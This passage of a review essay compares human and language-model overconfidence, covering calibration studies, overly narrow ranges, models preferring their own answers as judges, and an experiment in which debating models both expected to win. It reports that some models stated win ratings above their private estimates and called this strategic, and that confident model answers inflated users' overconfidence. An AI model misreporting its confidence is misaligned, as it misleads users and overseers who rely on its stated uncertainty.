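In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose more. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points and grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its confidence.

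Most of the harm came from answers that the models gave with less than 90% confidence. These answers did not make people more accurate, but they raised overconfidence by 13 points, or by 16 when people could see the model's confidence. Answers above 90% raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points and added at most about 4 points of overconfidence. Participants apparently took a figure such as 85% to mean that the answer was probably right, but by the relationship described above, an answer GPT-4o gave with 85% confidence had about a 41% chance of being right.

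### Asking for confidence without the answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested how closely confidence follows difficulty in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024. They took high-school and college questions in physics, chemistry and biology from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and expert-level questions in the same subjects from GPQA, which was written by people who had PhDs or were studying for them. The human data came from Moore and Healy's quizzes, which used different questions, so the comparison with people is loose.

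When the researchers asked Claude for an answer and a confidence rating together, it got 90% of the high-school biology questions right, with an expected calibration error of 2 points. On expert physics it got 29% right, with an error of 56 points. If all of that error was overconfidence, Claude's average confidence on the physics questions was still about 85%.

Xu and colleagues then separated the two requests. In one prompt, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. In another, it gave only the letters of its answers. The most useful comparison is with a "quiz" prompt that asked for the ten answers and the estimated score together, because the questions and the scale were the same. These are the average expected calibration errors over the nine combinations of subject and level:

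| Model | One answer with its confidence | Ten answers with an estimated score | Estimated score without answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The paper mistakenly swaps the averages for Claude and GPT-4o. It reports a 58% reduction in error for GPT-4o relative to the ordinary prompt, but that figure is Claude's. GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.

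A model's calibration error can fall without the model getting better at judging difficulty. Llama's and Claude's estimates mostly just moved down and stayed fairly flat across easy and hard questions, which helped on the hard ones and hurt on the easy ones. On college biology, where Claude got almost nine in ten questions right, its calibration error rose from 4 points to 17. Only GPT-4o's estimates followed difficulty noticeably more closely than before.

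Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it, but they do not settle how. People often judge their performance better once they have attempted the task. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which people and four chatbots all expected to do better than they did, and only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards.

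### Ranges that are too narrow

Asking for ranges tests overprecision more cleanly than the right-or-wrong questions in these studies. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used rough-estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The models gave ranges in powers of ten. When GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was asked for ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true figure, 63% of them did. For 95% ranges the share was 59%, and for 99% ranges it was 64%.

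Epstein and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it considered only some of the possibilities that its own evidence supports. If those possibilities hold 65% of the probability, a 90% range will contain the truth 0.90 × 65% = 58.5% of the time, and a 99% range 64% of the time. This fits the nearly constant hit rate, but so does a simpler explanation, that the model gives a range of typical width largely regardless of the percentage requested. Either way, GPT-4o-mini's written ranges left out uncertainty present in its output layer. Ranges that the researchers built from its token probabilities had hit rates of 85%, 89% and 90%.

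More capable models also give ranges that are too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, for 95% ranges on 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The ranges contained the correct value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, while Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 9.5%.

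These figures resemble the 30% to 50% that older studies found for people's 90% ranges, but Hobor and colleagues tested no people and asked about obscure statistics. Their results also cannot show that models got worse after GPT-4o-mini, because getting within a power of ten is much easier than getting an exact percentage. People and models clearly both err toward overconfidence.

Both teams brought hit rates close to the intended level with conformal prediction, which widens a model's ranges by an amount calculated from earlier questions with known answers. The correction works because the ranges are consistently too narrow, and it does not require the model to get better at recognising its own uncertainty.

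In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (2026), the psychologist Don Moore, Healy's coauthor, describes a proposal for a more direct comparison. People and models would each report a whole distribution of belief, which would count as overprecise if it were narrower than the true distribution. The description gives no results.

### Compared with whom?

Overplacement is harder to define for a model than for a person, because a model has no obvious comparison group. A student can rank herself against her class, but a chatbot could be ranked against the average person, an expert or another chatbot. A claim that the chatbot performs better may be true for one of these comparisons and false for another.

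Xu and colleagues had each model answer as a "randomly chosen person", an "expert" or a "layman". All three models were more confident as the expert and less confident as the layman, though their accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues call the first result overplacement, but they subtract in the opposite order from Moore and Healy. In Moore and Healy's terms, the models placed themselves too low relative to the expert and too high relative to the layman.

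Even this reading is doubtful, because the expert and the layperson were the same model following different instructions. A real layperson would get fewer expert physics questions right, so low confidence would be justified. The experiment shows that stated confidence depends on the role a model is playing, but it provides little evidence of how the model ranks itself.

It is easier to check whether a model overrates itself relative to other models. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and then judge pairs of answers, one of them their own. They kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answer better in 73% of these pairs, but its answer was correct in 66%. Weaker models underrated their own answers.

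Part of this preference depended on style. Replacing two words of a model's own answer with synonyms made the model less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng then had each model rewrite its competitor's answers so that both answers had the same style. The preference grew, though they had expected it to shrink further. When the styles matched, the models seemed to choose whichever answer they agreed with.

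This suggests how overplacement could arise without any wish to come first. Whatever led a model to a wrong answer is likely to also make it judge that answer correct and a competitor's correct answer wrong, so it ranks itself too high.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether language models know their own abilities. They asked 20 models, the newest from early 2026, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. If each model knew its own abilities, one that said it could answer a question should have done better on it than one that said it could not. It did only slightly better, and that advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for some models being better overall.

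Moran and Whiting found that when reasoning models were asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, they worked it out. That is a sensible way to find out, but it does not show that a model knows its abilities beforehand, so mathematics is not the exception it seemed to be.

The finding matters for overplacement because Moore and Healy's explanation assumes that people know more about their own performance than about other people's. If a model knows no more about itself than about other models, the explanation gives no reason to expect it to underplace itself on hard tasks and overplace itself on easy ones, as their students did.

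Moore has since designed a study that could test this. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as in the television game *Family Feud*, and then estimated their own and others' scores. The task measures all three forms of overconfidence. The platform collected forecasts of the outcome until 30 November 2026, and its page gives no results.

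The study could also show whether models with one form of overconfidence tend to have the other two. People do to some extent. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) found that individual differences in the three forms have a common core that is stable over time. This is compatible with Moore and Healy's negative correlation, which came from comparing quizzes of different difficulty. Moran and Whiting found a hint of something similar in models. Those that answered yes most readily on one benchmark tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

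### Models released in 2026

Newer models are sometimes very well calibrated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 19 models judge whether 198 portraits were photographs or AI-generated images. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tested in June 2026, was overconfident by 29 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about a month later, was overconfident by 0.1 points.

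Most of that difference was in accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was only about five points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's (about 93% versus 87.5%), but its accuracy was 34 points higher (about 93% versus 58.3%). Discrimination also improved. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was 8.5 points higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones, while for most of the June models the two were within two points of each other.

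Kim and colleagues had accuracy figures for 1,667 adults who judged the same portraits. Those in their twenties got 88.5% right and those in their sixties got 65.9%, so GPT-5.6 Sol would be correct to rank itself above either group. But the adults rated their confidence in a survey after the test, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' confidence in each image.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also from July 2026, on reading values from charts. The two studies together give these results:

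| Task | Model | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 93% |
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 83% |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 98% |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 97% | 89% |

In this table, GPT-5.6 Sol looks calibrated and Claude Fable 5 slightly underconfident. But Sánchez, who works for Toryx, also gave the models 41 harder questions that required searching financial documents. On these, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 83% of the time when it had only the relevant documents and 79% when irrelevant ones surrounded them. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's good calibration on charts may therefore have been partly luck, because it might have stated high confidence anyway and the chart questions were easy enough to justify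 it.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures. On the 87 it then attempted, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, so they were somewhat informative even at the limits of its ability.

### Why the studies disagree

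The difficulty of the questions explains a good deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation, some required spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, was underconfident on all four kinds. It shared the best Brier score, 0.103, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

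The same Claude model has very different results on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of extremely hard questions. Scale AI, which publishes the rankings, calculates calibration error from the confidence that models state. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures for 18 February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right with a calibration error of 46 points. With accuracy that low, nearly all of the error must be overconfidence. Mistakes in the benchmark may explain some of it. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that answers such a question correctly will be marked wrong and look overconfident.

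ConfidenceBench also has a human score, 0.105, which is almost as good as the best models'. It comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute for each question, so we can learn very little from it about people in general. Sun and colleagues' study is more informative because it compares models with a proper human group, though the models are much older.

The way researchers ask for confidence can matter more than the difference between people and models. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 short factual questions. When it gave its answer and confidence together, it averaged 87% confidence and got 31% right. When they asked for its confidence separately, it averaged 25% confidence and got 36% right, which made it underconfident. Its average confidence differed by 62 points between the two prompts, while GPT-4o and people differed by 24 points in Sun and colleagues' study. *Rethinking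 Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that revised prompts improved calibration and spread out the confidence ratings in every GPT, Claude and Gemini model it tested, both older and newer.

Model size has a less regular effect. Within a family, the larger model usually does better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a Brier score of 0.103, against 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although some of that gap reflects accuracy. Hobor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which larger models showed the human hard-easy effect, while smaller ones were overconfident at every level of difficulty. But in Sun and colleagues' study, the small Llama 3.1 8B was less overconfident than GPT-4o at the same accuracy because it stated lower confidence.

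Results on reasoning effort also conflict. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. In Hobor and colleagues' study, more effort made models' ranges wider relative to their estimates but did not significantly raise the hit rate. The type of question may explain the conflict, since longer reasoning can catch a calculation error but can't supply a health statistic that the model never learned.

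## Does overconfidence need a motive?

Psychologists disagree about whether people are overconfident mainly because they want something, such as self-respect or other people's trust, or mainly because they overlook ways they could be wrong. A language model could easily make the same oversight, whether or not it has motives.

### Beliefs that people want to hold

A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is pleasant or useful. The most familiar motive is self-esteem, since most people like to think of themselves as clever or kind. Another is hope, because someone who expects things to go well can look forward to them and worry less.

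Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, point out a problem with these explanations. Overconfidence costs traders money and leads chief executives into bad mergers, so it is unclear why evolution or culture would preserve a taste for beliefs that only feel good. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar has to keep two versions of events in mind, may feel guilty and may give himself away by hesitating or fidgeting. Someone who sincerely believes his own exaggerations avoids all three problems. According to the theory, he doesn't have to plan this, because natural selection produced the capacity for self-deception.

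### People who expect to persuade

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory in Munich, where 288 people took a short intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers then told half of them that they would meet other participants face to face and could earn €15 by convincing one that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. People who expected the meetings gave 62.0% on average, and the others gave 57.8%. The right average was 50%, because half of every group comes in the top two. In a second experiment with 400 people, those who expected the meetings gave estimates about five points higher than others with the same score.

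The announcement came after the test, so it could not have affected anyone's performance. It accounted for about a third of the overconfidence among people who expected to be interviewed. But people who expected no interview were also about eight points too confident, so the prospect of persuading someone cannot be the only cause.

The researchers also tested whether confidence persuades. They gave everyone a hint about their result that was correct 75% of the time, so some people became more confident than others with the same result purely by luck. In the interviews, each person said only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. Each extra point of private confidence raised the interviewer's estimate by about 0.3 points. Most of this effect remained after the researchers accounted for the stated number, so the person's manner must also have mattered. The effect did not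 appear among interviewers who had taken a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, but too few people in those sessions had received misleading hints to draw a firm conclusion.

In the second experiment, people who knew about the interviews in advance did no better in them than people who found out later. The later group's confidence had apparently caught up by the time of the interviews. Confidence rose more among people who believed it helps in an interview, as the theory predicts, but the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. The researchers found no sign that wishful thinking or guilt about lying explained the rise.

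Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, ran a similar experiment in writing. They gave 600 people an online quiz of 30 general-knowledge questions. Half of them first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their scores, with a reward for accuracy. The rest estimated first and then wrote the essay. Relative to actual scores, the estimates of those who wrote first were 0.8 of a question higher than the others'. On average, participants slightly underestimated their scores, so trying to persuade people raised their confidence without necessarily making it excessive. They did overestimate how they ranked against others, by 23 percentage points if they wrote first and 19 if they estimated first.

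Some participants in the online experiment could choose ten of their answers to check. Those who did the essay first had got 80% of their chosen questions right, compared with 67% for those who did the estimate first. Most of this difference arose because the estimate group picked unusually hard questions, not because the essay writers sought good news. When Soldà and colleagues repeated this part with 100 students in a laboratory, the essay writers did choose flattering questions, on which they scored 12 points better than on the whole quiz. The online experiment gave no clear evidence that being able to choose feedback made people's confidence rise further.

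### Arguing for a side

Debating competitions provide a test outside the laboratory because organisers randomly assign debaters to sides. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. After 15 minutes of preparation, and before anyone had spoken, debaters were about 7 points more likely than their opponents to believe factual statements that helped their own side. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win most of the debates on the same motion taking place in other rooms. This question excluded their own debate, so confidence in their own skill could not explain the gap.

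An hour of argument did not close these gaps. The gap on facts was 5 points afterwards, a change that could easily be due to chance. At the two competitions where the researchers asked about confidence again, the confidence gap went from 7 points to 8. Debaters could list more arguments for the other side than before, so they had taken in some of its case. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not clearly help either. The gap on facts stayed about the same, and the confidence gap fell from 9 points to 5, but that drop could be due to chance.

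Part of the explanation is how debaters prepare. They came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance explained 14% of the gap on facts and 44% of the gap in confidence. A debater who spends a quarter of an hour looking for arguments on one side, and doesn't correct for that, will find that side more convincing than it is, even if she isn't deceiving herself in order to win.

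Schwardmann and colleagues cannot tell whether the debaters' beliefs shifted because believing a position helps people argue for it, or as a by-product of preparing a one-sided case. Debaters whose beliefs already suited their side scored slightly higher, but again the statistical evidence was weak. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Some of those studies may have used unusually divisive topics, and researchers are more likely to publish large effects.

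### Does the motive survive a clear standard?

Logg, Haran and Moore (2018), in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, tested whether the desire to think well of oneself causes overconfidence. Their six experiments distinguished people's ratings of themselves as better than average from overplacement, which means ranking oneself higher against others than one's actual performance justifies. Motivation inflated the better-than-average ratings, but the effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers defined the trait or the standard of assessment more precisely. Task difficulty changed people's views of themselves more consistently than motivation did. This agrees with Moore and Healy's finding that students placed themselves too high on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones.

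The last of the six experiments suggests why vague questions matter. If nobody has said what makes a good driver, a cautious person can judge by caution and someone with fast reflexes by reaction time. Both may be right that they are above average by their own definition. Logg and colleagues conclude that earlier research may have exaggerated the role of motivation by relying on vague traits and measures. Motives could still influence which definition a person chooses, but choosing a favorable definition is much milder self-flattery than holding a false belief about a test score.

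However, motives can still affect confidence when the standard is clear. In Munich, people judged whether they had come in the top two on a test with right and wrong answers, and the prospect of an interview still raised their confidence by four or five points. The two results are compatible, because a person may have little need to feel superior and still gain from believing what she is about to tell an employer. Together, the experiments suggest that motives add modestly to overconfidence that already exists for other reasons.

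### Moore's theory of neglected possibilities

Overprecision was the most persistent form of overconfidence in Moore and Healy's research. Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposes that it comes from neglecting ways one could be wrong. There are often too many to consider, so people leave some out and feel surer than they should. The theory includes no role for self-esteem or persuasion, and Moore explicitly extends it to artificial agents.

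For example, an engineer is 90% sure that a repair will take between two and four weeks. She has allowed for bad weather and late deliveries. But there is a 30% chance of some problem that she hasn't thought of, and in that case the repair always takes longer than four weeks. If her judgment is otherwise sound, she will be right 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). In general, if *c* is her confidence, *q* is the chance of a neglected problem and *a* is her accuracy when one occurs, then

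overconfidence = *c* − [(1 − *q*)*c* + *qa*] = *q*(*c* − *a*)

In the example, this is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0), or 27 percentage points. Overconfidence grows with the chance of a neglected problem and does not depend on what the engineer wants to be true.

The theory predicts overprecision even where people have little pride at stake. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, had 446 people guess the weights of strangers in photographs and say how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds. On average, they were 66% confident, but only 36% of their guesses were that close. Few people probably care much about their skill at guessing weights. But the task was also hard, so noise in people's confidence would make them look overconfident even if they had neglected nothing.

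Overprecision also appears when people don't have to state any confidence. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes experiments in which participants estimated a quantity, and either overestimating or underestimating it was the worse mistake. The less people know, the further they should move their estimates away from the worse mistake, just as a traveller who is unsure how long the drive to the airport takes should leave early. Participants adjusted their estimates less than they should have, given how much they knew, so misunderstanding questions about probability doesn't fully explain their overprecision.

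### What would count against it

Some results fit the theory less well. In a second experiment by Moore and Schatz, people guessing weights gave ranges that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true figure. The ranges contained it 69% of the time, so they were too wide. Moore says his theory explains why the form of a question matters so much, and perhaps asking for a low and a high figure reminds people of more possibilities. But older studies asked for ranges in much the same way, at 90% instead of 50%, and found that they were far too narrow. A simpler explanation for both results is that people give a range of roughly the same width whatever percentage the researcher requests. Such a range would tend to be too wide for 50% and too narrow for 90%. Moore and Schatz cite evidence that people make 50% ranges about as wide as 98% ranges.

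Moore and Schatz respond that such ranges may be a poor measure of how sure people feel. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to the older studies that are among the best-known evidence of overprecision.

The formula also has difficulty explaining underconfidence, which it produces only if the neglected possibilities make an answer more likely to be right. That would be unusual, yet the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on the easiest questions. Moore, one of the researchers, does not rely on neglect alone to explain their results. The paper attributes the hard-easy effect to noise and adds that fallible agents will also be wrong because of relevant facts they don't know they lack.

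A more basic problem is that the theory can seem true by definition. Anyone who is overconfident has given too little weight to being wrong, so we can always say that they neglected something. To test the theory, researchers need to measure neglect separately from overconfidence. They could ask people to list ways an answer might be wrong, then check whether those with fuller lists are less overconfident at the same level of accuracy. If they aren't, that counts against the theory. The theory would also be incomplete if a motive could raise confidence without changing which possibilities people consider. There is some hint of this in the debating study, where the imbalance in arguments explained less than half of either gap.

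Researchers can partly measure neglect in language models. In Epstein and colleagues' study, the ranges GPT-4o-mini wrote left out answers to which its output layer gave some probability. This is close to the neglect Moore describes. If a fact was missing from the training data, that would be a different kind of neglect, and examining the output layer would not reveal it.

### Two models that both expect to win

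In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran a debating competition between ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The models argued in pairs over six policy motions, in 60 debates. Each model gave three speeches per debate and privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 after each one. The average rating was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing their opponent's case, and 83.3% after the closing speeches.

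Every debate has one winner, so calibrated ratings would average 50%. We therefore don't need to know who won to tell that the models were overconfident. This matters because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

In 61.7% of the debates, both models ended by claiming at least a 75% chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong. Each model gave its rating just after writing a speech that its opponent had not seen, so the two had different information, and both could reasonably be hopeful in a particular debate. A debater may also be right to grow more confident after seeing that the other side's case is weak. But calibrated debaters cannot expect to win more than half the time on average, or become more confident on both sides as the debates go on.

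The researchers then varied the conditions. In the second, third and fourth rows of the table, each model debated a copy of itself.

| Condition | After opening speech | After closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies, told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, with each side's rating visible to the other | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Copies, told that the chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
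| Models asked to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

The method has some weaknesses. The instructions called the rating a "bet" and encouraged the models to think of it in dollars, but the size of a bet is not a probability. A gambler who is 60% sure of winning at even odds and wants the most money on average should bet everything. The averages also hide differences between models. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave itself only a 43% chance, on average, after its opening speech against a copy of itself. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

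Human debaters also overrate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep in which American college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average. Their answers varied far more than the models' did, so many students must have expected to lose. Two opponents who each claim 65% disagree by 30 points about how likely one of them is to win. Two models that each claim 72.9% disagree by about 46 points, and by about 67 points at the end of the debate. Schwardmann and colleagues found a gap of only 6 points, but they had asked about other people's debates. Their results most resemble the models' in that hearing the other side did not bring opponents closer to agreement.

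### Motive, imitation or neglect?

The models' ratings could reflect a wish to win, habits learned from human writing, or a failure to weigh the other side. These explanations lead to different predictions, and the experiments let us test some of them.

The models did not give higher ratings when the opponent could see them, as the second and third rows of the table show. They should have if they were trying to intimidate the opponent or impress an audience. The models sometimes gave a higher rating than the estimate in their private notes, and in a few cases they described the rating as a strategic choice. But where the notes contained a number, this exaggeration was about as common with private ratings (14.8%) as with public ones (15.7%).

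*CRAwDAD* (2025) provides further evidence against a wish to win. Two models debated questions about cause and effect, and either could change its answer. A model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer, and it usually rose considerably when its opponent persuaded it to switch. A debater who wanted to win would hardly become surer after losing the argument. Some of the rise may be justified, because agreement between two models is evidence that an answer is right. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a model that had started with a wrong answer and more than 90% confidence.

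Imitation is harder to rule out. Models learn from text in which people who argue for a side usually say that it is right, and a model playing a debater may write what a debater would write. Xu and colleagues found that asking a model to answer as an expert or a layperson changed its stated confidence. Prasad and Nguyen note that the average opening rating of about 73% is close to the 70% that people tend to mean by "probably". Michael and colleagues likewise say that models round their confidence to multiples of 5% because they imitate people. If imitation explains the ratings, they reflect how debaters talk and may have little to do with an assessment of the debate.

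The evidence for neglect comes mainly from the last row of the table. When told to think about why their opponent could win, as well as why they themselves would, models raised their confidence by 3 points during the debate instead of 10 or 11. Telling models only that they faced a highly skilled opponent also reduced the rise, to about 7 points. The first result is what we would expect if the models had been leaving out the other side's strengths. It is not decisive, because the request may also prompt a model to imitate a more modest speaker. The request also did not remove the initial overconfidence, since the models still began at 67%.

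Another possibility, between imitation and neglect, is that a model's own arguments raise its rating of its chances, much as one-sided preparation raises a debater's confidence. Before giving the rating, the model has written at least one speech arguing that its side is right, and it produces the rating from text that includes this speech. Kim and Kang's experiments showed that the preceding text can greatly change a model's token probabilities for the same answer. Models' preference for their own output, which a later section covers, could have a similar effect.

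Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the finished debate to a fresh copy of the model, one that took no part in it. If its ratings averaged 50%, the overconfidence must have come from taking part. They could then falsely tell another fresh copy that it had written one side's speeches. If that copy favoured "its" side, playing the role would be enough to produce overconfidence, even without any arguing.

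### Should we ascribe motives to models?

One argument for attributing motives to a model is that psychologists also infer motives from behaviour. Schwardmann and van der Weele define self-deception as a change in confidence caused by the consequences of holding a belief. They treat the term as a useful metaphor and do not claim that a person has a true belief hidden behind the false one. Their participants may not have known why their confidence rose. By this standard, we could say a model had a motive if it became more confident whenever persuasion would earn it a higher score and less confident whenever accuracy would, without deciding whether it feels or wants anything.

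The argument against is that a fixed habit can look like a motive. If raters prefer confident answers and preference training makes such answers more common, the trained model may sound confident everywhere, even where confidence brings it no benefit. Rewards in training would have produced the habit, but the model would not be sounding confident in order to gain anything. The Munich experiment provides good evidence of a motive because the researchers changed what people could gain from confidence after the test was over. The closest equivalent in the model debates was letting the opponent see the ratings, which changed almost nothing.

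As discussed earlier, researchers have no agreed way to identify a model's private belief, so they cannot distinguish a model that has deceived itself from one that only overstates its confidence. Ascribing a motive too readily could also lead developers to the wrong remedy. Reassurance, which might help a person who is overconfident because he fears looking foolish, will not help a model that has simply left out half of the evidence.

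On present evidence, we do not need motives to explain why models are overconfident. This could change if experiments showed that a model's confidence varies with its incentives when the questions and the available evidence stay the same.

### A test for applying human findings to models

Findings about human overconfidence apply better to an AI model when the cause in people has a counterpart in the model. Research on people suggests four main causes.

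| Cause | How it works in people | What to look for in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Confidence follows the real chance of being right only loosely | Stated confidence that changes too little as questions get harder |
| Neglected possibilities | People do not think of some of the ways they could be wrong | Answers that leave out possibilities, and overconfidence that shrinks when the model considers them |
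| Audience reward | Listeners favour confident speakers, who learn to sound sure | Raters who prefer confident answers, and training that makes such answers more common |
| Motive | People become surer when a belief is pleasant or useful to them | Confidence that rises when only the benefit of being confident has changed |

Audience reward and motive are easy to confuse because a person who has learned that others reward confidence may also want those rewards. For a model, the two need separate evidence. Researchers can check whether training rewarded confidence by examining raters' choices and comparing models before and after preference training. Evidence of a motive would have to come from how the finished model responds to incentives.

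When a finding has several causes, only part of it may also apply to AI systems. In a Munich study, people who expected an interview were 12 points too confident. About 4 of those points came from the prospect of persuading someone, which gives us no reason to expect the same of a model unless it responds to incentives in a similar way. People who expected no interview were still about 8 points too confident. A model could share that overconfidence if it came from noise or neglected possibilities, but probably not if it came from self-esteem.

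## Why do people reward confidence, in speakers and in machines?

Listeners have good reason to favour confident speakers, because confidence is often a sign of accuracy. Suppose two colleagues give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one confidently and one doubtfully. If people who sound that confident are right 70% of the time, people who sound that doubtful are right 50% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the confident colleague has a 70% chance of being right. A listener who knows nothing else should believe her. But sounding sure is easy. If everyone learns to do it, confident speakers will be right less often, and listeners who still trust them will be rewarding overconfidence.

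### Overconfidence and status

Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) proposed in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* that people overrate themselves partly because doing so earns them status, meaning respect and influence in a group. The first three of their six studies tested whether overconfident people gain status, the fourth examined how they gain it, and the last two tested whether wanting status makes people overconfident.

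Skilled people tend to rate themselves highly and may deserve respect, so studies of overconfidence have to separate it from ability. In one study, people placed American cities on a blank map and privately judged how they ranked against others, then did a similar task with a partner. The researchers measured overconfidence as the part of a person's self-rating that their score did not predict. For example, if people who place eight cities correctly put themselves at the 60th percentile on average, someone with the same score who chooses the 80th has overrated herself by 20 points. When partners rated each other afterwards, they saw the overconfident people as more competent and gave them higher status.

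By this measure, someone who knows a lot of geography but happened to get unfamiliar cities will also look overconfident, and her partner would be right to admire her knowledge. Anderson and colleagues therefore also changed people's confidence experimentally, using random assignment to determine who was overconfident. Overconfidence still led to higher status.

The status advantage of overconfidence lasted beyond a first meeting in one study of first-semester MBA students, described in PsyPost's *why are people overconfident so often*. The students marked the historical names, events and books they recognised on a list that included some invented ones. At the end of the semester, those who had claimed to know the most invented items had the highest status in their groups.

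The fourth study used a method named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik to find out which behaviours explained the effect. The method correlates each behaviour with overconfidence and with how competent the person seems to observers. A behaviour can help explain the effect only if it correlates with both. Overconfident people spoke more, used a confident tone, offered more answers and seemed calm, and their peers took all of this as evidence of ability.

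In the last two studies, people with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident, and experimentally increasing that desire made people more overconfident. This is evidence that wanting status motivates overconfidence, though Moore's later experiments with Logg and Haran suggest that the motive may be weak. But people can be rewarded for overconfidence even without that motive. Someone who is too sure only because she has overlooked ways she could be wrong will still speak first and sound calm, and her colleagues may respect her for it.

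### When others find out

In most of these studies, people had little chance to discover how good their colleagues were. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) reports three studies in which group members received clear information about everyone's performance. They gave confident people higher status at first, and after seeing the information they did not give overconfident people lower status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

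People can lose favor when others learn that their confidence was unjustified. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which an eyewitness who had been confident but wrong about one memory became less believable about others. Evaluators of job applicants at first preferred the more confident candidates, but passed them over after learning that they had exaggerated an important skill, even though they were as skilled as their rivals.

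Tenney and colleagues noticed that the witnesses had put their confidence into words, while the group members studied by Kennedy and colleagues had mostly shown it through posture and tone of voice. If a witness says "I'm certain it was him," evidence can contradict that claim. A colleague who talks loudly and interrupts people hasn't said how sure she is, so if she turns out to be wrong, she can deny that she was ever confident, which Tenney and colleagues call plausible deniability.

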